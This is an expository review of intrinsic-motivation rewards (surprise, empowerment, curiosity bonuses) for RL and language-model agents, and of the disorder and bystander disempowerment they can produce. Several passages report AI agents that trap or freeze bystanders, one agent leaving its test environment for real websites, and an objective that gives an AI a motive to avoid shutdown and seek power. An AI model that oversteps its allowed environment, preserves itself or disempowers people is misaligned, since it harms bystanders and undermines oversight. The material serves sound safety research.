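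Supporters of active inference, the theory of behaviour built on this principle, usually reply that surprise depends on what an organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from their entropy relative to a model, H[S|m]. The model includes expectations from evolution or experience, such as not being dehydrated. If a person's model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being hungry in the dark, the surprise is about 10 bits at every moment in that situation. The surprise is only 3 bits for an ordinary scene with a probability of 1 in 8, so the person should leave the room.

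A second reply adds a reward for information. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, agents choose actions based on both what they expect to learn and how well the results match their preferences. The paper notes that humans don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, though a bat might. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (2025) uses both criteria in a neural-network agent.

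Some supporters have also argued that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that this "optimism" would equally explain why an agent went into the room, if it expected to be in dark rooms.

I think the first reply works for animals but doesn't help SMiRL. A SMiRL agent has no fixed expectations, and its model keeps updating, so the 10-bit penalty for sitting in the dark would soon shrink to almost nothing. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, make a similar point about any reward without built-in preferences. A designer can supply preferences. When Berseth and colleagues started the *Tetris* model with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent built something like a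 checkerboard. But the designer is then specifying what the agent should achieve, much as they would with a task reward.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, put a surprise-minimising agent in a maze where nothing moved, and it learned to stand still. In the gridworld of Fickinger and colleagues, an agent trained with SMiRL stayed in dark rooms or turned to face the wall so that it couldn't see the lights. Facing the wall makes the agent's view predictable without changing the room, so a reward for predictability, like one for surprise, doesn't necessarily change how orderly the environment is.

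An agent may accept more surprise now to have less later. Berseth and colleagues built a "haunted house" in which enemies chased the agent until it reached a safe room, and the doors moved every episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. With an added novelty reward, the agent learned to search for the doors, although searching raised its surprise at first.

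### Two policies with opposite aims

Adversarial Surprise, the method that Fickinger and colleagues propose, tries to avoid both the noisy television and the dark room by making two policies compete. They take turns controlling the same agent:

1. The Explore policy acts for a fixed number of steps, such as 32.
2. The Control policy takes over from wherever Explore left the agent. It receives log p(o) for its observations, much like SMiRL.
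3. Only the second half of Control's turn counts, which gives it time to restore order.
4. Explore receives the negative of Control's total.

Explore is therefore trained to create disorder, and it gains most when that disorder is hard to undo. It gains little from causing a problem that Control can fix within half a turn. This incentive makes for a good training exercise in simulation, but it would be worrying in a robot in a real building.

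Fickinger and colleagues prove that the game leads to exploration under certain conditions. They assume that the agent can always tell from an observation which state it is in, although the same state may produce many different observations. The entropy of its observations then splits into two parts:

H(observations) = average noise within each state + H(states visited)

An agent that maximises the whole sum favours noisy states, and this preference grows exponentially with the noise. If it could divide its time freely, it would spend four times as long in a room with 2 bits of noise as in a silent one, and 1,024 times as long in a room with 10 bits. An agent that minimises the sum picks one of the quietest states and stays there.

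Suppose the agent can get from any state to one of the quietest states within Control's turn of T steps. If Control plays perfectly, it always ends up in one of them, so Explore can't affect the noise term and can raise the total only by varying which quiet state Control ends up in. According to the theorem, the agent then comes within T steps of every state in the environment.

That falls short of visiting everything, and the guarantee gets weaker as turns get longer. The guarantee also depends on quiet places being close to everywhere else. In a large building full of flickering screens, Control might never reach a quiet spot in time, and Explore could earn its reward from the screens.

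In gridworlds with four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, the Adversarial Surprise agent eventually visited every room. It explored more rooms per episode than agents using random network distillation or SMiRL. Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games without rewarding them for points, then compared their scores. Adversarial Surprise scored highest in three games and SMiRL in *Freeway*. They ran each method six times and used the top three runs, so these were best-case comparisons.

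In a gridworld with one noisy room, one dark room and a door between them, Control first learned to go to the dark room. Explore learned to return to the noisy room and move as far from the door as possible, so that Control couldn't get back in time. Control then learned to lock the door during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get out. Each policy limited what the other could do, although neither was rewarded for control itself. In another gridworld, the combined agent used the switch to stop the lights about as often as SMiRL did, and more often when its model forgot earlier observations after each round.

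### Two sets of skills in one agent

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two aims without a contest. They point out that simply adding the rewards doesn't work, because the sum still favours either more surprise or less. Their agent instead uses one neural network with two sets of skills. A skill here is a list of 64 numbers that the network receives along with the state, and that changes how it behaves. During the first half of each episode, the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the agent receives

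reward = log(1 + average distance to the most similar recorded transitions)

During the second half, the numbers lie between −1 and 0 and the reward has the opposite sign.

The main test was a benchmark with a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, each with four tasks. The agents practised for 2 million steps without a task and then trained on each task for 100,000 steps. Across all 12 tasks, the mixture's average score (leaving out the highest and lowest quarters) was 6% higher than that of the best earlier method, which used only the surprise-maximising half. Most of the gain came from the four-legged robot:

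| Method | Jump | Run | Stand | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Surprises | 674 | 485 | 911 | 635 |
| Maximising half alone | 541 | 376 | 717 | 460 |
| Random network distillation | 681 | 455 | 875 | 581 |

Random network distillation did nearly as well on this robot, so an agent didn't need a reward for predictability to get a high score. The minimising skills were also of little use on their own. Before any training on the tasks, they scored 45 for running, compared with 370 for the maximising skills. Zhao and colleagues don't show exactly how the minimising half helps.

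The benchmark has no randomness, so in another test they disturbed the two-legged robot's actions on 30% of steps. This lowered the maximising method's scores but hardly affected the mixture's. Without the disturbance, the robot generally did best when the agent spent more than half its time maximising surprise. Its running score was 599 at 60%, compared with 531 at 50% and 515 at 30%. In two *Doom* maps, which are already noisy, the mixture beat a version that only minimised surprise, by 510 to 462 and by 63,497 to 51,793.

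These scores measure how quickly an agent learns tasks, not how much disorder it creates. Zhao and colleagues warn that nothing in the method stops an agent from damaging property or itself.

### Choosing the aim by what the agent can change

A fixed half-and-half split ignores the environment, so Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose. At the start of each episode, a simple learning algorithm decides whether the agent will maximise or minimise surprise. Afterwards, the algorithm gets this feedback:

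feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

H(agent) is the entropy of the states the agent visited, and H(random) is the same quantity for an agent that acts at random. If H(random) is 100, a minimiser with an entropy of 95 gets feedback of 5%, and a maximiser with an entropy of 150 gets 50%. The algorithm would then mostly choose to maximise.

The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in a static maze, where it found the exit, and to minimise surprise in *Tetris*, where it survived. A third environment contained randomly moving butterflies, which disappeared when the agent caught them. The surprise-minimiser caught them to make the scene less varied, while the surprise-maximiser avoided them. On a large map, the adaptive agent chose to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small map, minimising and maximising surprise changed the entropy by about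 the same amount, and the agent ended up avoiding them.

In five simplified Atari games, the adaptive agent consistently chose the aim that changed entropy more, but it scored well in only some of them. In the original *Freeway*, where the player must cross a busy road, the surprise-minimiser scored zero, although SMiRL had been the best method on that game in Fickinger and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps an agent can make the game predictable either by avoiding the cars or by never stepping into the road, and which it learns depends on the details of training.

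The feedback rewards the size of the change, regardless of direction. An adaptive agent in a tidy room may therefore choose to make a mess, because it can add far more disorder than it can remove. That could be useful for practising skills in a simulator, but it would be a bad rule in a home.

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between aims keeps changing what the agent is supposed to learn. Their method, called PRIME, aims for a single reward:

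reward = information gain − λ × irreducible noise

At first, an agent with this reward should explore the button and the lever. Once it knows how both work, the button costs it 2λ per press and the lever costs nothing, so it should leave the button alone. In practice, PRIME uses visit counts to estimate information gain. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on small versions of the maze and butterfly environments, with 15 runs per method:

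| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement among models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well in both, but so did random network distillation, which has no penalty for noise. PRIME's success rate in the maze fell to about 4% by the end of training because there was nothing left to learn.

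The butterfly result complicates the idea that rewarding surprise leads to disorder. PRIME's agent caught butterflies mainly because a scene with fewer of them counted as new under its novelty reward, and this made the environment calmer. The surprise-maximising agent of Hugessen and colleagues kept the butterflies alive. Whether an agent creates order while seeking novelty therefore depends on how its reward defines novelty.

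### How much noise is already there

Hugessen and colleagues also varied the number of butterflies on the large map, keeping everything else the same. When there were very many, a random agent caught a lot of them by accident. Avoiding them was the easiest way to differ from the random agent, so the adaptive agent chose to maximise surprise. When there were very few, a random agent caught almost none, and the adaptive agent chose to minimise surprise and caught nearly all of them. At densities in between, it switched between the two objectives.

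Which reward has more effect depends on how much entropy remains under random behaviour and how far the agent can raise or lower it. The number of moving objects is a poor guide to this. A surprise-maximiser can add the most entropy in a quiet place that it can disturb. In a noisy place, it can often earn its reward by watching, though the humanoid that jumped off the cliff shows that it sometimes does more. A surprise-minimiser has little reason to act in a quiet place. It has the strongest reason to take control where it can stop much of the noise, including noise from people.

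## Experiments with agents that maximise their own or a user's empowerment

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to take control wherever it can, whether or not this makes its surroundings more predictable. Few researchers have built such agents, and hardly any of their experiments included someone the agent could harm. The best evidence of harm comes from experiments with a newer kind of agent, an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment while other people share the room.

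### Rebuilding a block world

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes agents in a simulated world loosely based on *Minecraft*. The world consists of cubes, each empty or filled with earth. An agent has 12 actions. It can move in four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of the six neighbouring cubes, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing.

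The agents have no task and don't learn. They start with an exact model of the world and choose each action as follows:

1. The agent works out what the world would look like after each of its 12 actions.
2. From each of these states, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions. (There are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, far too many to check.)
3. It counts the different places where the sequences end and takes the logarithm as its estimate of empowerment.
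4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The researchers tested three agents with different bodies in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five levels. The first agent could climb one block at a time. It usually dug down and used the blocks to build something like a staircase, which gave it access to the upper levels. The second could fly, so blocks were only obstacles. It dug through the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks it removed, but often left the corners standing because clearing them would have gained it little. The third could neither fly nor climb, and it usually stayed where it was because it could not have got out of a hole.

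The third agent's estimate still included the places it could have reached by digging. It kept those options open by never digging, much as Turner and colleagues expect most optimal agents to leave a vase intact at first.

These agents changed their surroundings a lot, but in an orderly way. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) compared an earlier version of the climbing agent with one that acted at random. After about 100 turns, the climbing agent had built stairs, while the random agent had left the earth almost untouched. In SafeLife, by contrast, the random agent did the most damage, probably because SafeLife's patterns are fragile, whereas a misplaced block of earth just stays where it is.

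Other trials added lava, which kills any agent next to it. A dead agent can't go anywhere, so its empowerment is zero. The agents therefore avoided the lava without any separate reward for staying alive. When a stream of lava cut off most of the world, the agent usually carried over a block, built a bridge and crossed. When lava spread across the ground, agents built small islands, dug caves with sealed roofs, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials.

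Salge and Polani hoped that an agent rebuilding the world for itself would also make it better for others, as insects do when they build a hive together. The later paper partly tested this, without adding a second agent, by estimating how much empowerment agents with the other two bodies would have in the builder's place. An agent with the same body as the builder could use the stairs straight away. But the climber and the flyer each produced a world that usually gave the other two bodies less empowerment than it gave the builder. This doesn't show that the other bodies would have been better off in the original world.

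The agents' estimates also counted only locations, so they would presumably have treated the wall of somebody's house like any other earth.

### Several agents that each want control

When agents share a world, one agent's control can depend on another's. Salge and colleagues describe earlier work in which, in some scenarios, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, while in others, selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment.

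Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, give a clear example of the first kind. Each agent treats the actions of the others as noise. In the simplest case, where one action affects one sensor reading, their measure becomes

empowerment = ½ log₂( 1 + own influence / (sensor noise + others' influence) )

where each influence is a variance. If an agent's own influence is 15 and the sensor noise is 1, its empowerment is 2 bits. If a neighbour then adds an influence of 4, it falls to 1 bit.

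Their first experiment had two pendulums with an elastic tendon between the tips. Each agent controlled a motor at its own hinge and maximised its influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, and the tendon kept the weaker one from doing the same. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright together. Each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent, though the dominant agent's stronger motor may explain part of the difference.

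The second experiment had 125 agents moving like a flock of birds. Under the usual rules, each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, and soon the whole flock moves the same way. The agents' average empowerment falls as they align, because each has less control over its own direction. When the agents also steered to maximise their own empowerment, the flock never settled on one direction and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. By the usual measure of alignment, this flock was almost completely disordered, even though the two streams formed a clearly visible pattern.

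Game designers can also make an agent reduce somebody else's options on purpose. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) proposes computer-controlled opponents that maximise their own empowerment and minimise the player's. Such an opponent also tries to stay where it can affect what the player perceives, so that it has more chances to interfere later. Because its objective includes reducing the player's options, we can't learn from it whether ordinary empowerment-seeking would also reduce them.

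An agent may also satisfy this kind of reward without taking over. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it can stay in a small area and switch between the many states available there. He proposes an environment with limited energy to force agents out of this habit. This could make them more adaptable, but it would also give them a resource to compete for.

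These experiments are thin evidence of harm. The weaker pendulum is the only clear case of an agent losing options as a side effect of another agent pursuing its own empowerment, and the two were tied together. None of the worlds contained people or anything fragile, and the agents calculated their empowerment from known physics instead of learning it. The experiments do confirm the prediction that these agents will reshape whatever limits them if they can.

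### Maximising a person's empowerment instead

Du and colleagues (2020) proposed "assistance via empowerment" (*AvE*), in which an assistant tries to increase a person's influence over the future without working out what the person wants. An assistant that guesses someone's goal may guess wrong, but clearing a blocked corridor is useful for many goals.

A person's empowerment is difficult to measure. Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that Du and colleagues approximate it by how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random. Myers and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to estimate it, which works in larger environments. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) use a simpler quantity, the number of choices open to the other agent.

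Shah and colleagues also tested agents that maximise another agent's empowerment. With two pendulums, when the agent on the right maximised the empowerment of the one on the left, the left pendulum stood upright even with motors too weak to get it there when agents maximised their own empowerment. In a flock of 100 birds, 99 maximised the empowerment of the remaining bird, the leader. They lined up with each other while the leader flew the opposite way, giving up their own freedom of direction to give the leader more. When an assistant helps one person in a shared building, the people who lose freedom may instead be others who never agreed to it.

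### When helping one person disempowers another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an assistant that serves one person (the user) while another (the bystander) is present. One of their examples is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, even though the assistant is not trying to hinder them.

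They use "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state given how everyone actually behaves, with no maximisation over possible behaviour. They add it up over an episode:

total empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ × empowerment at step t ]

and compare the bystander's total under two assistants:

disempowerment = total with a reference assistant − total with the trained assistant

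The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would be with the reference assistant. Suppose the bystander has 1.6 bits of empowerment at each of 50 steps with the reference assistant and 1 bit with the trained one. Without discounting, the disempowerment is 30 bits. This measure is based on what the bystander's own actions can still change, whereas attainable utility preservation is based on what the agent itself could still achieve.

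Yang and colleagues also give a condition for disempowerment. They call an assistant's action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over the episode, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The theorem states that the assistant disempowers the bystander if

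η × δ > ε

For example, if the assistant takes 10 extra trade-off actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits, and everything else restores at most 3 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits overall. A common case is a bottleneck, where the assistant closes a passage that the bystander needs and the user doesn't.

The proof seems to count some losses more than once, because the long-run loss assigned to an action includes the effects of what the assistant does afterwards. If the assistant walks nine steps to a door and shuts it, and the bystander loses 5 bits as a result, each of the nine steps may also count as an action that loses the bystander nearly 5 bits. The total could then come to almost 50 bits, and a real gain elsewhere could outweigh the actual loss of 5 while the condition still held. The general idea still holds, since an assistant that often harms the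 bystander while helping the user, and rarely does the bystander any good, will leave the bystander worse off. But that is close to a definition, and a designer can't use it to predict which assistants will behave this way.

### The gridworld tests

To find out how often it happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grids with walls and movable boxes. In the main experiments the grids were five squares by five. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Both follow a standard route-planning algorithm. Over 250 rounds of training, the assistant learns either to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead or to help the user reach the goal it infers they have. The bystander is not part of either objective.

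They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. This is the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

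The standard errors are about 5 percentage points, or 2 points for the 96% figure. The objectives don't differ significantly in the first two rows, but they differ a great deal in the last two, although both were tested in the same layouts. So the harm depends on the assistant's objective as well as on the room.

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Among assistants that maximised empowerment, those that could move any box did significantly less harm than those that could only push and pull nearby ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the more capable assistant had more ways to help the user, and so less need to get in the bystander's way. Under the other objective, the ability to move any box made little difference, but the power to freeze people made disempowerment almost universal.

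Their explanation for the 96% is that the bystander's movements interfere with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander stops the interference. They think the assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this because it already assumed that the bystander would move at random. This can't be the whole explanation, because random movement nearby still gives the user less control over their future, and an agent that maximises empowerment normally gains by removing noise. Perhaps one wandering bystander makes little difference to where the user can get in three steps.

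Yang and colleagues also watched what happened in some of the worst layouts, and found a different kind of harm at each level of ability:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this only when maximising empowerment.
- An assistant that could also pull arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This varied a lot between training runs.
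- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner where the bystander had started. The user's goal never appeared there, so moving the box was never worthwhile.
- An assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

In the third case, whether the bystander counts as disempowered depends on the reference assistant, which in these experiments acted at random. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant at all. A random assistant also blocks and freezes people by accident, so in other layouts this comparison may hide harm that a comparison with an idle assistant would reveal.

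The rates are also hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. If the experiments applied it literally, a second random assistant would "disempower" the bystander in about half of all layouts because of chance differences between runs. Most rates in the table are between 43% and 61%, close to that figure, and the two lowest are well below it. The 96% rate and the large gaps between the two objectives are much stronger evidence than the headline range of 27% to 96%. The average size of the loss would help, but the comparison doesn't include it.

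The measurement is also narrower than the definition. The algorithm estimates the bystander's empowerment by trying each possible first move and then letting everyone, including the assistant, act at random for the remaining steps. It therefore detects an assistant that has put the boxes in bad places, but would largely miss one that left the room open and reliably stepped in front of the bystander, even though the definition covers that sort of case.

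The layouts weren't typical rooms either. The program that made them looked for a starting position where boxes could trap the user, and put boxes there. The bystander also never adapts, whereas a real person who kept finding the assistant in the doorway might take another route, ask it to move, or switch it off. Yang and colleagues fixed the bystander's behaviour to isolate the assistant's effect, which is reasonable for a first experiment, but it doesn't show whether the harm would last.

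One attempted remedy was to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In tests on 110 other layouts, where people had to fetch a key before entering the goal, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more points, and the user earned fewer. With this objective, the designer has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

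### Counting everybody's power

A plain sum also treats two people with 2 bits each as equivalent to one person with 4 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that avoids this. They also replace empowerment with a measure of how many goals a person could reach, because they think power has more to do with reaching goals than with sending information through the environment.

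The AI system needs a list of goals a person might have and a model of how people behave when they have each one. It doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal. For each possible goal, C is the probability that the person reaches it, discounted for delay. Then

individual power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over the goals. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can certainly reach any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching any one of eight has only 1 bit, although the probabilities add up to four in both cases.

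The next step combines people:

aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

With ξ = 1, the value that the 2025 version suggests, two people's power combines like this:

| First person | Second person | Plain sum | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |
| 10 bits | 1 bit | 11 bits | Just under 1.00 |

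The last row shows the main protection for bystanders. If both people start with 2 bits and the second drops to 1, no gain for the first can fully make up for that loss. A manager's assistant with this objective couldn't justify taking every meeting room by the manager's gain.

The last step covers the future:

long-term power = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵗ 2^(−η × aggregate power at time t) )^ρ ]

The parameters η and ρ control how much weight the objective gives to periods of low power and to risky prospects. The AI system chooses its actions at random, with better actions more likely, instead of always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham intend this as a safeguard against optimising an imperfect objective too strongly.

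They expect this to give an AI system reasons to communicate clearly, follow instructions, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes and share resources fairly. The 2025 version also encourages commitments by requiring the system to model people as cautious, planning for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The system can therefore increase their power by ruling out actions, for instance by labelling its buttons accurately or promising to obey certain commands.

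These are predictions from the formulas. Both papers analyse simplified situations, and the 2026 paper leaves scalable estimates and empirical tests to a companion paper. So nobody can yet compare this objective with the plain sum on Disempower-Grid, which would be an obvious first test.

Heitzig and Potham's objective counts the goals people can achieve without weighting them by importance, so its results depend heavily on which goals are listed. They also depend on the model of human behaviour, since an error there could overstate someone's power. The objective is expected to give the AI system an incentive to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, because it can't help people if it isn't running. The system therefore has a motive to seek power as a means, even though the objective mentions only human power. Heitzig and Potham expect the value of human control to keep the system correctable,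 but that balance needs testing.

### Empowerment in language-model agents

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) apply the idea of maximising a user's empowerment to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They reason that someone writing predictable code has little empowerment, because each keystroke reveals little about where the program is going. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

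Empower trains an assistant using only code that people have already written. It picks a point in a program and uses a language model to find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If every token (a short piece of text) had a probability of 0.9 and the threshold were one half, the continuation would be six tokens long. The assistant then trains on that continuation.

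In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. With another language model simulating the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning.

This is the most practical result for assistance by empowerment, and Ellis and colleagues report no harmful side effects. But each assistant worked with only one programmer, so there was no bystander to harm. Yang and colleagues mention that a coding assistant could disempower other developers by making changes that break their work. Testing for this would require a shared codebase and several programmers.

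An assistant might also reduce its own user's power over time, because people tend to stop checking advice that is usually right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only talk and whose messages can increase the share of its advice that a person follows. In one worked example, the best strategy for an adviser rewarded for approval includes building up reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. The paper has no experiments with people, but it suggests that short user studies could miss this kind of loss.

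In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure empowerment without rewarding the agents for it. They record what an agent reads and does, then train neural networks to judge how likely various later observations are, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The more that knowing the action improves these predictions, the more influence the agent has over what it later observes. They tested older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, on imitation websites and customer-service tools.

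In three of the four kinds of website, agents with more empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. The exceptions are more relevant to disorder. On an imitation of Reddit, Qwen2.5 did badly but had about as much empowerment as some better agents. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. This gave it many more pages to visit, most of them useless for the task. In a retail customer-service test where every model mostly failed, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they kept making up invalid commands. Different invalid commands produced different error messages, which looked like influence over the environment.

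Neither agent was trying to maximise empowerment, so these results don't show that the objective causes such behaviour. They do suggest that an agent rewarded according to this estimate could learn to leave the places where it was supposed to work, or to produce a wide variety of errors, either of which could earn a high score.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could help to monitor agents. They removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration site and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a short memory of its previous step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. When it entered valid details, its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) A monitor could therefore flag when an agent gains access to much more of a system,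 without a list of what to look for. It would still need another way to tell whether the agent was supposed to have that access, since logging in was part of the job in this test.

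## Language models and open-ended systems: what has been observed and what is argued

Song and colleagues measured how much influence language-model agents had but didn't reward the agents for it. Other researchers train language models with rewards they call curiosity. Most of these rewards differ in an important way from the ones that led maze agents to watch static, so the earlier results only partly apply.

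Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that current language-model agents explore at random rather than out of curiosity. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so the same context always produces the same probabilities for the next word. A designer can raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, or draw many answers and keep the best. Both methods change how the designer samples from the model without improving its predictions about the world.

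Their example is an agent that studies a new material. A random explorer thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in an arbitrary order. A curious one works out what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and updates its hypotheses before choosing the next. For Amayuelas and colleagues, a curious agent must do four things:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
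2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes along the way.
3. It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the original observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited text it can take in at once.

An open-ended agent must also choose for itself what to investigate.

### Unpredictable worlds and unpredictable words

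Amayuelas and colleagues' main complaint is that many "curiosity" signals score the model's own output. A typical one is

bonus = −log π(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the model gave to the text x that it wrote. On average, this bonus equals the entropy of the model's own choices.

Under prediction-error curiosity, an agent earns nothing by setting a familiar lever at random. With a bonus for unlikely actions, it earns 2 bits each time it picks one of the lever's four settings at random, even if the lever is disconnected. A language model with such a bonus can therefore earn it by writing less predictable text, without a noisy television or any change outside the text.

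The classical arguments apply more directly to systems that predict their environment. Amayuelas and colleagues name three such systems: SENSEI, WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery. WorldLLM keeps a set of written hypotheses about how its environment behaves and revises them as it acts. Its best results came from rewarding prediction error, so a source of noise could in principle trap it. AutoDiscovery compares a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and searches for hypotheses that shift the belief a lot, an objective closer to information gain.

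Amayuelas and colleagues consider three replies, the first being that a model does learn within its context window, since its predictions improve as it reads more. They accept that this may meet their first two conditions, but point out that the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and loses the improvement when the context runs out. They mention an attempt to train a policy that seeks learning progress in a model's context, but it worked only when actions didn't change the environment, which excludes every case in which an agent could create disorder.

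The second reply is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction isn't enough, and cite a finding that such agents often discover useful information and then ignore it. The third reply is that reinforcement learning updates the weights. They answer that these updates come between episodes, too late to guide what the agent investigates next.

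This last answer may settle which agents count as curious, but it offers little reassurance about disorder, which depends on what the reward favoured during training. An agent can learn a habit in training and carry it out later with fixed weights. The maze agent that kept firing at the walls, for example, would presumably have continued if its designers had stopped training it.

### Bonuses for unlikely text

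Many language models learn to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a solution, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and training makes successful solutions more likely. After a while, the solutions tend to become nearly identical and the model stops finding better ones. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and they reward unlikely or varied text to delay it.

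Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, average −log π over the tokens in a solution and add a capped version to the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ, α × bonus )

If κ is 4 and ω is 1, a correct solution worth 1 can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong one worth −1 can earn at most −0.75. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus as a precaution, because they expected that a model might otherwise write strange, low-quality text to collect it. They don't measure how often this would happen.

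The bonus raised a small model's average score on four sets of maths problems from 48.2 to 50.6, but only when the bonus's weight ω shrank during training. With a constant weight, the average for the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, stayed at 48.2 and the entropy of its output kept fluctuating.

Dai and colleagues also found that the bonus kept the model more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, a benefit that has little to do with variety. With ordinary training, the model gradually became equally confident in both. The bonus prevented this because it was smaller for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones.

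Their second method comes closer to rewarding reducible uncertainty. It trains several estimators to predict how well a partly written solution will turn out, and rewards the model where their predictions disagree. The disagreement fell steadily during training, as expected if more data reduces the uncertainty. With 16 estimators, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6.

### When the text turns to noise

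The best evidence of drift into noise comes from a cruder method that directly rewards the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this bonus. Entropy did not explode at a bonus weight of 0.001, but at 0.005 it had risen sharply by step 40, and the model's answer to a competition problem was mostly meaningless. Its probabilities for the first token had become almost uniform across the vocabulary.

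The size of the vocabulary helps explain this. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that the related model Qwen2.5-7B chooses from 152,064 tokens, of which typically fewer than five have a probability above one in a million. A choice between two sensible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while a uniform choice among all 152,064 has 17.2 bits. Almost all the extra entropy the model could gain would therefore come from tokens that make no sense in context. Jiang and colleagues also suspect a chain reaction, in which one odd token makes the next harder to predict.

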